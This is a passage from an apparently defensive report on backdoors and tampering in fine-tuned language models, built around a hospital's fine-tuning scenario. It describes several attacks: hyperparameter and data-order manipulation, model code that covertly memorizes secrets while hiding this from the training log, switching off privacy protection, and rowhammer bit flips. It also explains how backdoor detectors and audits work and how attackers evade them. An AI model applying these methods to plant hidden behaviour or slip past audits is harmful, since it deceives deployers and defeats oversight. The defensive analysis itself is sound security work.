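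Rahaman and colleagues give the original share of one image as 0.02% and the effective share as 20%. CIFAR-10, one of their datasets, has 50,000 training images, so one image is 0.002% and the effective share there may have been closer to 2%. The success rates don't depend on this figure, but it matters to anyone using the formula to predict an attack.

An attacker could in principle achieve the same amplification through a configuration file, although a sampling weight of 1,000 for one source would be hard to miss. Smaller weights are common because teams often oversample the data they consider most valuable. Nobody appears to have measured how much these smaller weights would strengthen a backdoor in a language model.

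### Keeping an inherited backdoor

If the backdoor is in the base checkpoint, the attacker wants the opposite settings, a low learning rate and a short run, because they weaken the backdoor less. Kurita and colleagues' backdoor survived better at the lower of the two learning rates they tested.

The most detailed study of such settings is *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (Lachnit and Karame, 2025). In federated learning, many participants train copies of a model on their own data, and a central server combines their updates. The study examines how the honest participants' settings affect a backdoor that malicious participants plant. It measures the backdoor's lifespan, which is the number of training rounds after the attack ends during which the backdoor still works on more than half of triggered inputs. The period after the attack resembles the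 hospital's situation, because everyone still training is honest and the backdoor is already in the weights.

Lachnit and Karame started from an oddity in the published evaluation of an attack named A3FL, where the honest participants' learning rate dropped sharply just as the attack began. When they kept the rate constant at 0.02, the backdoor's success after the attack fell by about 42% and its lifespan by up to 79%, while accuracy on clean inputs fell by up to 9.7%. With carefully chosen settings, they shortened the lifespan by 98.6% while losing only 2.9 percentage points of clean accuracy. They also reviewed 15 papers from leading venues and found that researchers had mostly chosen the honest participants' settings ad hoc, which made some attacks look stronger than they were.

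The result implies that an attacker would benefit from keeping the victim's learning rate low. The size of the effect may be different for the hospital, which trains one language model on one machine. Lachnit and Karame studied classifiers in federated training, which averages many updates in each round.

Freezing layers is a more certain way to protect a backdoor, because frozen weights don't change. *DeepVenom*, by Cai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, notes that some earlier backdoors in image models survived only when the victim trained just the last layers. Cui and colleagues' P-Trojan backdoor also kept its full success rate in a language model when they froze part of the weights. An engineer could plausibly justify freezing most layers as a way to save memory.

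### LoRA rank and initialization

With LoRA, an attacker could also change the adapter's rank r and the random initial values of matrix A. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied both settings, in theory and by experiment, in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*

Their argument starts from how training on one input changes the model's output for another. Take a layer with input x and an error signal e, the gradient of the loss at that layer's output. One step of full fine-tuning changes the layer's output for a different input x′ by

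−η e (x · x′)

In LoRA, matrix B starts at zero, so only B changes in the first step. Leaving out the scaling constant, the output for x′ then changes by

−η e (Ax · Ax′)

The adapter thus compares the two inputs only after A has compressed them, for instance from 4,096 numbers to 8. Liang and colleagues argue that this makes backdoors harder to plant, because the model has less room to learn a trigger separately from its normal task. The compression also makes mislabelled examples harder to separate from correct ones, so random label errors should do more damage. A higher rank or larger starting values in A bring the adapter closer to full fine-tuning. The proof assumes extremely wide networks in which these relationships stay constant during training, so the experiments are stronger evidence.

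Most of the experiments used BERT-large, a 2018 model, on six binary classification tasks, and the team repeated every run five times. When they planted a backdoor in 0.1–0.45% of the training examples, LoRA kept up to 30% more accuracy on triggered inputs than full fine-tuning. When they flipped the labels of 5–35% of the examples, LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning. Raising LoRA's rank from 4 towards 512 made label flipping less harmful and the backdoor more effective.

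The comparison is complicated by the learning rates, because Liang and colleagues trained low-rank adapters at 0.00003 and both high-rank adapters and full models at a tenth of that. By the influence formula, the lower rate should have weakened the backdoor in the high-rank runs. The backdoor was stronger in those runs, so that result is probably sound. The lower rate may explain part of why the high-rank runs were less affected by flipped labels.

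Smaller starting values in A also improved resistance to backdoors under the standard initialization. With two other initialization methods, the differences were no larger than the variation between repeated runs, so the evidence for this setting is weaker.

In another test, the team fine-tuned a generative model, Llama-3.2-3B, on general instructions, 2% of which carried a backdoor that made the model answer requests it would otherwise refuse.

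| Backdoor method | Attack success, full fine-tuning | Attack success, LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 90.9% | 84.8% |
| Sleeper Agent | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| VPI | 86.9% | 84.8% |

All six percentages are multiples of 1/99, which suggests that the test used 99 prompts and that the gaps amount to two to six prompts. LoRA therefore gives a hospital very little protection against a backdoor at this level of poisoning. The test did not vary the rank or the initialization, so it does not show how much an attacker would gain by changing them in a generative model.

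### Training hard enough to weaken safety

Training settings can also make a model less safe without poison or a backdoor, because they partly determine how much harmless data weakens its safety training. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi et al., 2023) reports that when Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on ordinary instructions, larger learning rates and smaller batches generally made it more willing to answer harmful requests. Both changes increase the factor η/b in the influence formula, so each example moves the weights further from the values that safety training gave them.

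In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied the problem from the defender's side. By carefully choosing the learning rate, batch size and number of steps, they cut the share of unsafe responses in Llama models from 16% to about 5% without making the models less useful. An attacker could deliberately choose bad values for the same settings. Neither team tested that, but a difference of this size between two reasonable-looking configurations shows that these settings give an attacker something to exploit.

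A high learning rate might look like good engineering to the hospital if the summaries improved. A reviewer can't treat a low rate as safe either, because it helps an inherited backdoor survive fine-tuning.

### When poison changes the settings

Many teams choose their settings with a program that trains the model on several candidate values and keeps those that do best on a validation set (examples held back from training). Someone who poisons the training data can therefore influence the settings without access to the training configuration.

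Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021), in *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters*, demonstrated this with logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. The setting was the strength of a penalty on large weights, λ. They described the contest as

min over λ, max over D_p, of L_val(w*)

where w* stands for the weights that training produces from the clean data, the poison D_p and the chosen λ. The attacker picks the poison that maximises the error on the validation set, and the defender picks the penalty that minimises it.

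On three image tasks, such as telling a handwritten 0 from an 8, more poisoned data led the procedure to choose a stronger penalty. This limited the poison's effect, so error rose less than it did with a penalty chosen on clean data and then kept fixed. Earlier studies had held the penalty constant, which, according to Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, made the classifiers look more fragile than they were.

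This reassuring result assumes that the attacker can't alter the validation set and wants to raise the overall error, which the validation set reveals. A backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy nearly unchanged, so the same procedure is unlikely to correct for it. It could even favour a backdoored model, since the backdoored version scored higher in a test by Souly and colleagues. Logistic regression has far fewer weights than a language model, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on one.

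### Attacks that only reorder clean data

Data order matters because each update starts from the weights that the previous one left. Suppose a model has a single weight θ, ten training examples pull θ towards 0 and ten pull it towards 1, and each step moves θ a tenth of the way to the example's target. Starting from 0.5, θ ends at about 0.71 if the ten examples for 1 come last and 0.29 if they come first. If the two kinds alternate, starting with an example for 0, it ends at about 0.52. All three runs use the same twenty examples once each, but a system that answers "yes" when θ is above 0.6 would do so only after the first run.

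Shumailov and colleagues (2021) turned this into an attack in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*. Their attacker adds nothing to the dataset and changes no labels. To plant a behaviour, the attacker first works out the gradient g* that poisoned examples would produce, then searches the clean data for a batch B with nearly the same gradient:

B = arg min ‖∇L(θ; B) − g*‖

Training on that batch changes the model's weights almost as training on the poisoned data would. The attacker repeats the search as training proceeds. An attacker without access to the weights of the victim's model can use gradients from a substitute model trained alongside it.

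The attacker can reorder whole batches, move examples between batches, or repeat some examples and leave others out. The third method still uses only clean data, but it changes how often the model trains on each example, so it alters the sampling weight in the influence formula as well as the data order.

Shumailov and colleagues tested attacks on data order against image and text classifiers. Disrupting training proved easier than steering it, and a single epoch of badly ordered data could slow learning or undo progress. They also planted backdoors in the image classifiers.

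Planting a backdoor this way in a large language model would probably be harder. The attacker needs clean batches whose gradients resemble that of a poisoned batch, and gradients over billions of weights can differ in many more directions. Fine-tuning also often lasts only a few epochs, which gives the attacker fewer steps to influence. An attacker who controls only the random seed has even less power, because they can try many random orders and keep the most harmful one but can't choose each batch.

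Control over data order is more useful to an attacker who has also poisoned the data. In Souly and colleagues' Llama tests, further training on clean data weakened the effect of the poison. A script could therefore save the poisoned rows for late in the run, when little clean training would follow. A comment in the script about "curriculum learning", which means arranging examples from easy to hard, would make this look normal.

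### Model code that memorizes secrets

Training code gives an attacker far more freedom, and some of that code arrives with the base checkpoint. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines what a malicious publisher could do with the Python files that define a model's architecture. This is a different team from the Li and colleagues who wrote the survey of fine-tuning security.

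The victim in their study trains on an isolated machine with its own training script and data. The attack only requires the victim to accept the publisher's model code. The attacker never sees the data, the machine or the finished weights, and can only query the deployed model. Nearly half of the 60 leading text-generation models on Hugging Face require users to run such code, according to the team's survey.

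In the first of the attack's three stages, the code searches for secrets as the training text passes through the model. The code receives numbered tokens instead of readable text, so it uses a table that records which tokens contain digits, certain symbols or words that usually precede a password. In real company emails, this search found 98.9% of the sensitive passages, and 84% of what it flagged was sensitive.

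Next, the code gives each secret an identifier and builds an extra training example whose question contains the identifier and whose answer contains the secret. It stores these examples and replays them in later steps. The answer also includes a short check code computed from the secret, so the attacker can later tell a real secret from one the model made up.

Finally, the code trains the model on the extra examples by adding a term to the loss that always equals zero but has a nonzero gradient. The training log therefore shows the ordinary loss while the model also learns the secrets. To limit damage to the model's normal performance, the code applies these hidden updates only to the later layers.

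The main tests of the attack used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with LoRA. Artificial secrets were inserted into public datasets, at about 0.37% of all tokens, and an attempt counted as a success only when the model reproduced both the secret and its check code exactly. The success rate was 98.4% for programming, 99.1% for email summaries and 100% for medical questions. Scores on the normal tasks fell by 1–3% relative to clean fine-tuning. An earlier method that tampers only with the base weights recovered none of the secrets.

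| Fine-tuning method, medical questions | Secrets recovered exactly |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% |
| LoRA | 100% |
| LoRA with the last eight blocks of layers frozen | 99.8% |
| QLoRA, which compresses the base weights during training | 90.4% |

Three other models with 7 or 8 billion parameters gave similar results with LoRA. The attack has limited capacity. When the share of secrets rose to 0.68% of tokens, success fell to 67% in the 3-billion-parameter model and 85% in the 8-billion-parameter one.

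Success fell from 99.75% to zero when the replay of stored secrets was switched off, which bears directly on the influence formula. A secret that appears once gets too small a share of the updates for the model to memorize it, and repeating it makes that share large enough.

The hospital's notes have no names, but they could still contain phone or insurance numbers. LoRA wouldn't help, although it does block the trap units Feng and Tramèr designed. Keeping the model on an internal server would help more, because an outsider couldn't send it questions. The malicious code made training take 13.8% longer, and its logic was visible to anyone who followed the data through the source files, although four code scanners and 30 reviews by AI models failed to identify it. The simplest protection is to choose a model that doesn't need custom code.

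Rahaman and colleagues' extension can also steal the training settings. It encodes the learning rate, batch size and three other settings in 14 bits and spreads each bit over 1,024 weights. Anyone who has the published weights and a secret number can recover the settings. Recovery worked without error in all 57 runs, on five language models including LLaMA-2-7B, and the encoding had almost no effect on the quality of their text. A hospital's learning rate has little value to others, but a company may have used weeks of computing time to find its own.

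### Safeguards that the recipe can switch off

Filtering, privacy protection and evaluation usually run as steps in the training script. Anyone who can edit the script can therefore skip the filter, raise its threshold until it removes nothing, or evaluate a different checkpoint from the one it saves.

Privacy protection deserves a closer look because it limits the influence formula directly. DP-SGD, the usual way to apply differential privacy, shortens each example's gradient to a maximum length C before it averages the gradients and adds the noise. Apart from the noise, one example can then move the weights by at most

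ηC/b

in a step, however unusual its content. An attacker can undo this with a very large C and a noise level of zero, while a line in the log still reports that the feature is on.

Li and colleagues tested DP-SGD against their secret-stealing code at a fairly strict privacy level, and it reduced the attack's success to zero. It also removed more than half of the improvement that fine-tuning had brought on the main task, so an engineer would have a legitimate reason to turn it off. Li and colleagues add that malicious model code could detect the protection and disable it during training. This is plausible because the model code and the protection run in the same program, but they don't report an experiment in which the code does this.

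The hospital can remove part of this risk by running its evaluation as a separate job, on the saved file, with code that the author of the training script can't edit. The privacy step is harder to separate, because it has to act on every update.

### Memory faults during a run

An attacker may be able to alter a run even when the base model, data, settings and code are all genuine. DeepVenom, the attack by Cai and colleagues, uses rowhammer, a weakness of ordinary memory chips. When a program reads one row of memory cells very often, charge leaks from neighbouring rows and can flip some of their bits. The attacker's program needs no special privileges, but it must run on the same physical machine as the victim's training job, as can happen in a shared cloud.

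Flipping a single bit can change a weight considerably. In the standard 32-bit format, one flip turns 0.5 into 1.0. Earlier attacks flipped bits in finished models, and reloading the weights from disk removed the damage. But if a bit flips during fine-tuning, the next update starts from the altered weights, and the script eventually saves the result.

The attacker prepares by fine-tuning several copies of the same public base model. These copies differ from the victim's model, so the attacker searches for a trigger and a small group of bits that work across all of them. Once the victim's job is running, the attacker flips those bits, then repeats this with other groups later because ordinary training gradually erases the effect.

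Across four image models and five datasets, the backdoor worked on an average of 97.8% of triggered inputs after 11 to 49 flips in total. Accuracy on normal inputs fell by only 0.1%. The backdoor also survived when the victim used a different optimiser or learning rate from the attacker's, or continued training afterwards.

The attack is demanding because the attacker has to know which base model the victim uses and for what task, and needs a small part of the data. Cai and colleagues mainly attacked training on ordinary processors, where the weights are in the machine's main memory. Their result shows that matching digests for every input can't rule out a change during the run. It doesn't show that the hospital's rented machine is vulnerable, because the hospital's 7-billion-parameter model would train on graphics processors with their own memory.

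### The case for attacks through settings alone

In language models, the evidence is strongest for attacks using malicious code. Li and colleagues attacked four modern models under realistic fine-tuning conditions and recovered nearly everything they targeted. Attacks that amplify a single poisoned example, plant backdoors through data order, or exploit memory faults have worked in image models, but their success rates can't be assumed to hold for language models.

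Settings fall somewhere between the two. Experiments on language models show that the learning rate affects how many poisoned rows an attacker needs, whether an inherited backdoor survives and how much safety training remains. But the researchers varied these settings as choices an honest victim might make. None of these studies measured how much harm an attacker could do by controlling only the configuration file and choosing values that a reviewer would accept. Such an attacker would also need poison or a backdoor from another source, unless they only wanted to weaken the safety training.

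No real attack through hyperparameters alone appears to be publicly documented. One likely reason is that people who can edit the settings can often edit the code too, and by editing the code they can choose the behaviour they want. Another is that such an attack would be hard to recognise. If the hospital found that its learning rate had been three times too high, the engineer could call it a typing error, and nothing in the finished model would prove it was deliberate.

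## Why tests, scanners and audits miss a tampered model

A finished model contains no record of how someone made it, so a hospital that suspects tampering has to look for signs in the files, the weights, the training data or the model's behaviour. The detection rate of such a check is the share of tampered models it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean models it flags. Judging a check requires both rates, because a check that flags every model has a perfect detection rate. Most researchers have measured the false-alarm rate on only a handful of clean models.

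### Benchmark scores and file scanners

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, and a backdoor doesn't affect the score unless some of them contain the trigger. In *Patronus*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in BERT in three ways and then fine-tuned it on ordinary tasks. On film reviews, the clean model scored 92.7% and the backdoored ones 91.9–92.1%, although the triggers worked on 76–100% of inputs. In spotting offensive posts, all three backdoored models scored higher than the clean one.

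Safety benchmarks have the same gap. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) fine-tuned 13 models through OpenAI's service, eight with published attacks and five with harmless data. They had an AI agent audit the models and score each one's risk from 0 to 10, and they ran every audit 20 times. When the agent's only tool was a standard benchmark of 330 harmful requests, it flagged the tampered models in 19.4% of audits, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Many of the attacks produce harmful answers only if the request takes a certain form, such as a cipher, a particular system prompt or a trigger, and the benchmark used none of these.

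File scanners look for malicious code, and poisoned weights contain none. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls malware scanning and ordinary software security the first line of defence against code hidden in model files, and treats poisoned weights as a separate problem. Scanners also miss some of the code they are meant to find, as they did with the fake Qwen2 model and the model code that memorizes secrets. Neither case includes a false-alarm rate.

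### Comparing weights with the original

If the hospital has a repackaged version of a well-known model, its engineers can subtract the original weights from the suspect ones and examine the difference. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, uses this difference to find the trigger without running the suspect model. For a weight matrix W and a token k, the method computes

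s(k) = ‖(W_suspect − W_reference) x_k‖

where x_k is the input that the matrix normally receives when the text ends in that token. A large s(k) means that fine-tuning greatly changed how the layer reacts to the token.

The raw values are nearly useless, because every fine-tune of a given base model tends to change its reaction to the same tokens. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares several clean fine-tunes with each other, calculates the mean μ(k) and standard deviation σ(k) for each token, and ranks tokens by

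z(k) = (s(k) − μ(k)) / σ(k)

The top-ranked token was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. The method flags a model as backdoored if its highest z exceeds that of clean models. At first it wrongly flagged two of six clean models, because those two had been trained with a different learning rate. After Khilar rescaled the differences to a common size, the method flagged none of the clean models and still flagged every backdoored model in that test.

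An attacker who knows the formula can defeat it by adding s(k) for the trigger to the training loss as a penalty. Khilar built eight such models from two trigger designs. The method no longer identified the trigger in any of them, while the backdoor still worked every time and ordinary accuracy stayed the same.

The experiments used one artificial task and no model above 0.5 billion parameters. Tampering may be harder to detect in larger models. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose score fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion, where 0.5 is guessing. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), on a US research programme on backdoor detection, similarly concludes, as quoted by Khilar, that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

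The method also needs an original that the hospital trusts. It might expose a repackager who tampered with Alibaba's model, but if the tampering is in Alibaba's own release, the backdoor is in both sets of weights and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

### Common ancestry

Weights can also reveal which model another one descends from. In April 2026 Cisco published the Model Provenance Kit, an open-source program described in Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage*. It first compares the two models' architectures, which settles many cases. If that leaves doubt, it computes five signals from the weights:

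- how the token embeddings lie in relation to each other
- how the sizes of the embeddings vary
- the values in the small normalization layers
- how the overall size of the weights changes from layer to layer
- the direct similarity of corresponding weights

The program combines these into one score between 0 and 1. It leaves out shared vocabulary because developers often reuse a tokenizer when they train a model from scratch.

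Cisco tested the program on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs. At a threshold of 0.70, it classified 107 of the 111 pairs correctly. The published precision of 98.1% and recall of 94.6% correspond to one false match and three missed matches. The program recognised all ordinary fine-tuned and quantized versions. The errors involved drastic changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers with half the width.

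The program helps when documentation is missing or false. If someone found a backdoor in a popular base model, for example, the program could help locate models derived from it whose developers never declared the connection. Its database covers about 150 base models.

A match doesn't show that nobody has tampered with the model, because the program is built to recognise a model after fine-tuning, and an attacker can plant a backdoor by fine-tuning. The last of the five signals shows how little such a change registers. It is the cosine similarity

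cos(w, w′) = (w · w′) / (‖w‖ ‖w′‖)

which is about zero for independently trained models. If fine-tuning adds a change δ at right angles to the original weights w, the similarity becomes

1 / √(1 + ‖δ‖²/‖w‖²)

In Khilar's models, a clean fine-tune changed the weights by about 0.1% of their overall size, which gives a similarity of 0.9999995. A backdoor of the same size would give the same value. The program can therefore support a publisher's claim that a model derives from Llama, but the hospital can't use it to find out what else the publisher trained into the model.

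### Reconstructing the trigger

An engineer who found the trigger would have strong evidence of tampering, because anyone could test it on the model. Patronus, a method by Zhao and colleagues, searches for words that have an abnormal effect on the model's internal representation of a text. In a clean BERT model, inserting a candidate word barely changed the representation, with a similarity of 0.97 between the versions before and after. In a backdoored one, inserting the trigger cut the similarity to 0.08 and gave different texts almost identical representations. Patronus tries many words, using gradients to choose promising replacements, and flags those that have both effects.

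Patronus found at least one trigger in all but one of 436 backdoored models and raised no alarm on 15 clean ones. The paper reports recall of 98.3% or more because the family with the single miss averaged 98.3%. But when Zhao and colleagues looked for every trigger, only 53% of the words Patronus flagged in backdoored models were ones they had planted. They think the others are side effects of planting several triggers at once. These extra words don't affect whether a model is identified as backdoored, but a hospital that blocked all flagged words would also block harmless ones.

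Patronus targets backdoors that tie a trigger to a fixed internal representation, and most of the tests used BERT-like models that classify text. Microsoft's scanner is designed for models that generate text. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, exploit the fact that a model often memorizes the examples used to poison it. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and lets it continue, with 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned examples, including the trigger.
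2. It collects fragments that recur in these outputs.
3. It places each fragment in front of ordinary prompts and calculates a loss from the model's reaction.
4. It tests the ten fragments with the lowest loss and flags the model if one of them changes the answers enough.

For a fragment x, the loss in step 3 is the average over the test prompts of

L(x) = γ L_attention + δ L_entropy + ζ L_divergence

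with γ, δ and ζ as weights. The first term is low if the rest of the prompt pays little attention to the fragment, in the technical sense that it draws little information from it. The second is low if the fragment makes the output highly predictable, and the third if it makes the model's normal answer unlikely. Bullwinkel and colleagues observed all three effects with real triggers.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made the model output one fixed sentence, and five of six backdoors that made it write insecure code. It was also run on 13 clean models and flagged none of them. In one of the five insecure-code cases, the reconstructed trigger looked nothing like the real one but still worked. Models often react to part of a trigger or a variation of it, so the scanner doesn't need to find the exact phrase.

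Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 21%, the scanner would have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 13 models, since (1 − 0.21)¹³ ≈ 0.05. The scanner's design should make false alarms somewhat less likely, because it flags a model only after a fragment has visibly changed the model's answers.

In step 4, whoever runs the scanner also has to decide which changes count. To detect the fixed sentence, Bullwinkel and colleagues measured whether answers became alike, and to detect the insecure code, they counted vulnerabilities. To catch a clinical model that leaves out drug allergies, the hospital would need a different measure and would have to think of it in advance.

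Some backdoors have no trigger phrase for the scanner to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a backdoor that reacts to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test used a simpler procedure than the scanner's first step, so the result is better evidence about backdoors triggered by a topic than about the scanner's detection rate. A backdoor triggered by input length, like MetaBackdoor, has no trigger text for the model to memorize. If a model misbehaves only after fine-tuning, the scanner has nothing to find at download, so the hospital would have to scan the model again after fine-tuning it. Because the scanner makes a model repeat its training data, that second scan could also print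 patient notes.

### Backdoors trained unusually hard or lightly

To test detectors, researchers usually plant the backdoors themselves, using ordinary training settings. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) tested three detectors on backdoors that the attacker had trained much harder or more lightly than usual. PICCOLO and DBS reconstruct triggers, while Meta Classifier learns to recognise backdoored models from statistics of their weights.

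On a standard set of 140 models from the TrojAI programme, half of them backdoored, all three performed reasonably well.

| Detector | Backdoored models detected | False alarms on clean models |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 81% | 4% |
| DBS | 69% | 17% |
| Meta Classifier | 69% | 0% |

The team then planted its own backdoors, using two datasets and three kinds of trigger, and tested the three detectors on them, which gave 18 comparisons. Backdoors trained unusually hard were more difficult to detect than ordinary ones in 12 of the 18, and so were those trained unusually lightly. In one case, Meta Classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to zero.

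Lightly trained backdoors and very heavily trained ones escape detection for different reasons. An attacker who trains lightly stops as soon as the backdoor works. The model then assigns a lower probability to the attacker's answer, so a scanner may not flag the right trigger even if its search reaches it. After very heavy training, only the exact trigger works, and nearby inputs no longer provide the gradients that guide a search towards it. Heavy training also changes the weights so much that they no longer resemble those of the backdoored models used to train Meta Classifier.

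The study used a small classifier, RoBERTa-base, so its numbers don't carry over directly to a 7-billion-parameter model. But it affects how to read the results for Microsoft's scanner, because Bullwinkel and colleagues trained all 45 of their own backdoored models until the models stopped improving. An attacker who stopped much earlier might leave less memorized text for the scanner to extract, and their experiments don't test this.

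### Inspecting internal activations

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model processes text, and estimates whether the model is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which probes reached an AUROC above 99% on deliberately backdoored models. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Some of these probes were trained only on general pairs of contrasting statements that didn't include the trigger.

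*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that continue an English text in French or German when it contains a trigger. Patterns in the activations separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. But the researchers already knew the triggers, and the patterns that detected a trigger didn't always control the switch in language.

Neither result includes a false-alarm rate, and a high AUROC doesn't determine one, because the rate depends on how high a score must be to raise an alarm. If the hospital's model processed 2,000 notes a day and the probe raised false alarms on 1% of them, clinicians would have 20 of these to check each day.

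A probe can assess only the text that the model processes. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, and a defender checking a model before use normally doesn't have them. Once the model is in use, a probe could still catch the backdoor the first time a note containing the trigger arrived.

Finding the trigger from activations is harder. Qin, Hua and colleagues simplified the task by assuming that the defender already knows the harmful action and only wants to learn when it occurs. They studied meaningful triggers, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their tools worked in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

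### Reviewing the fine-tuning data

Egler and colleagues also gave their agent the fine-tuning data, access to the model before and after fine-tuning, and other tools. They chose attacks whose individual training examples pass content filters, so the agent had to notice patterns across examples. The table shows how often it flagged the tampered models.

| Tools available to the agent | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
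|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus a benchmark adapted to the suspected attack | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools, including data summaries and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The data was most useful as a source of ideas for tests. In one audit, the agent worked out a cipher from three training examples, asked the model a harmful question in that cipher and decoded the answer. Summaries of the whole dataset helped it find an attack that made up only 1% of the rows. Subliminal learning, where the data consists of harmless-looking numbers, was the hardest attack to detect.

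The best-known result, 56.2% detection at a 1% false alarm rate, comes from a small test. It included only 100 audits of harmless models, so 1% is a single false alarm. Raising the threshold enough to avoid it cuts detections from 90 of 160 audits to 10. The 100 audits also covered only five harmless models, and a sixth might have scored quite differently. Some false alarms had good reasons. For instance, the model fine-tuned on a low-resource language occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests.

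Repeating the audit caught more attacks. A single agent detected 5.6% of attacks without a false alarm, while a second agent that reviewed ten audits of the same model detected 49.4%. In both cases, the audits used only the data and questions put to the models. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, and newer models might do better.

This kind of audit suits a company that offers fine-tuning and trusts its own base model. Egler and colleagues assume that the model is harmless before fine-tuning. The hospital can't assume that, and finding no problems in the dataset wouldn't rule out a backdoor that was already in the download.

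### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

All the failures so far could in principle be shortcomings of particular methods. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for certain networks no efficient method can succeed, even with access to all the weights. Let A be any efficient test that reads a model's weights and returns 1 if it considers the model backdoored. Undetectability means that

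|Pr[A(M_backdoored) = 1] − Pr[A(M_clean) = 1]| ≤ ε(n)

where n measures the size of the problem and ε(n) shrinks faster than one divided by any power of n. The first probability is the test's detection rate and the second its false-alarm rate. If the two are practically equal, the test is no better than flagging models at random.

In Khilar's summary, the theorem has three main assumptions. First, the network has two layers and uses random features, meaning that training doesn't change the random numbers in its first layer. Second, the attacker constructs the weights directly and can replace those numbers with others that look random but contain a hidden pattern. Third, no efficient algorithm can find such a pattern. For one type of network, this relies on the difficulty of continuous learning with errors, the problem of detecting a hidden periodic structure in noisy data. For the other,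 it relies on the difficulty of sparse principal component analysis, the problem of finding a faint direction in the data that involves only a few variables.

The theorem doesn't cover language models, because they have dozens of layers and training changes nearly all their weights. Later work comes somewhat closer to covering them. Khilar cites one result that extends undetectability to pretrained image models, including vision transformers, whose architecture resembles that of language models. Another covers a class of deep networks and holds even against an auditor with unlimited computing power.

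These proofs concern a malicious publisher who can set the weights freely. An attacker who can only supply poisoned data has less control over the model. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that ordinary training has to learn the trigger from the poisoned examples, so it can't pick up a trigger that is too hard to learn. If that is right, poisoned data can't plant the kind of backdoor the theorem describes. The hospital may still fail to find the backdoors that poisoned data can plant, because every existing tool may miss a backdoor that is detectable in theory.

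### Raising the attacker's cost

Defenders can reply that a detector doesn't have to be perfect, as long as it catches enough tampered models to make the attack costly. Microsoft takes a related position, recommending its scanner as "a single component within broader defensive stacks". If a detector catches a share d of tampered models and each attempt is independent, an attacker needs on average

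1 / (1 − d)

attempts to get one past it. That is 2.3 attempts at the auditing agent's 56.2% and about eight at the Microsoft scanner's 36 out of 41. Each failure can cost the attacker an account and alert others to the method.

The weak point of these detectors is that they rely on attackers not designing backdoors to evade them. Researchers have published how the detectors work, and in several cases the code, so an attacker can test a model privately and upload only a version that passes. The detector then hinders the attacker only if evading it is difficult or damages the backdoor.

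The evidence is mixed on how easily attackers can evade detectors. Zhao and colleagues combined two attacks with three ways of evading Patronus. Only one of the six combinations still had a high attack success rate, and Patronus still found most of its triggers. But the penalty that defeated Khilar's method did not reduce accuracy or attack success, and Yan and colleagues evaded detectors just by changing ordinary training settings.

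False alarms limit how widely anyone can use a detector. Suppose one in 10,000 of the hub's 3.2 million models had a backdoor, and the hub scanned them all with a detector that had the auditing agent's detection and false-alarm rates. It would correctly flag about 180 models and wrongly flag about 32,000. False alarms are less of a problem for trigger reconstruction, because staff can check an alarm by trying the proposed trigger.

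A hub or a large company can do the most to make attacks harder, since one successful scan of a popular base model protects everyone who builds on it. The hospital has only one model to check, so it can investigate a false alarm. A scan that finds nothing makes a backdoor with a fixed phrase and a fixed response less likely, but it is much weaker evidence against one triggered by a topic, the length of a note or fine-tuning itself.

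## What a model signature proves, and how widely models are signed

The hospital can check whether the files it downloaded are the ones the publisher released, even though it can't reliably find a backdoor by examining its base model. This check requires the publisher's signature and a tool that both sides can use. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group that works on open-source security, released the first stable version of such a tool in April 2025. In June it named the tool's signature format OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format.

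### From a folder of files to a signature

Suppose the publisher of the base model releases four files. The tool first computes a digest of each one. The digests below are invented and shortened.

| File | Digest |
|---|---|
| weights-1 | 7c1e… |
| weights-2 | 40ab… |
| configuration | e95d… |
| tokenizer | 13f8… |

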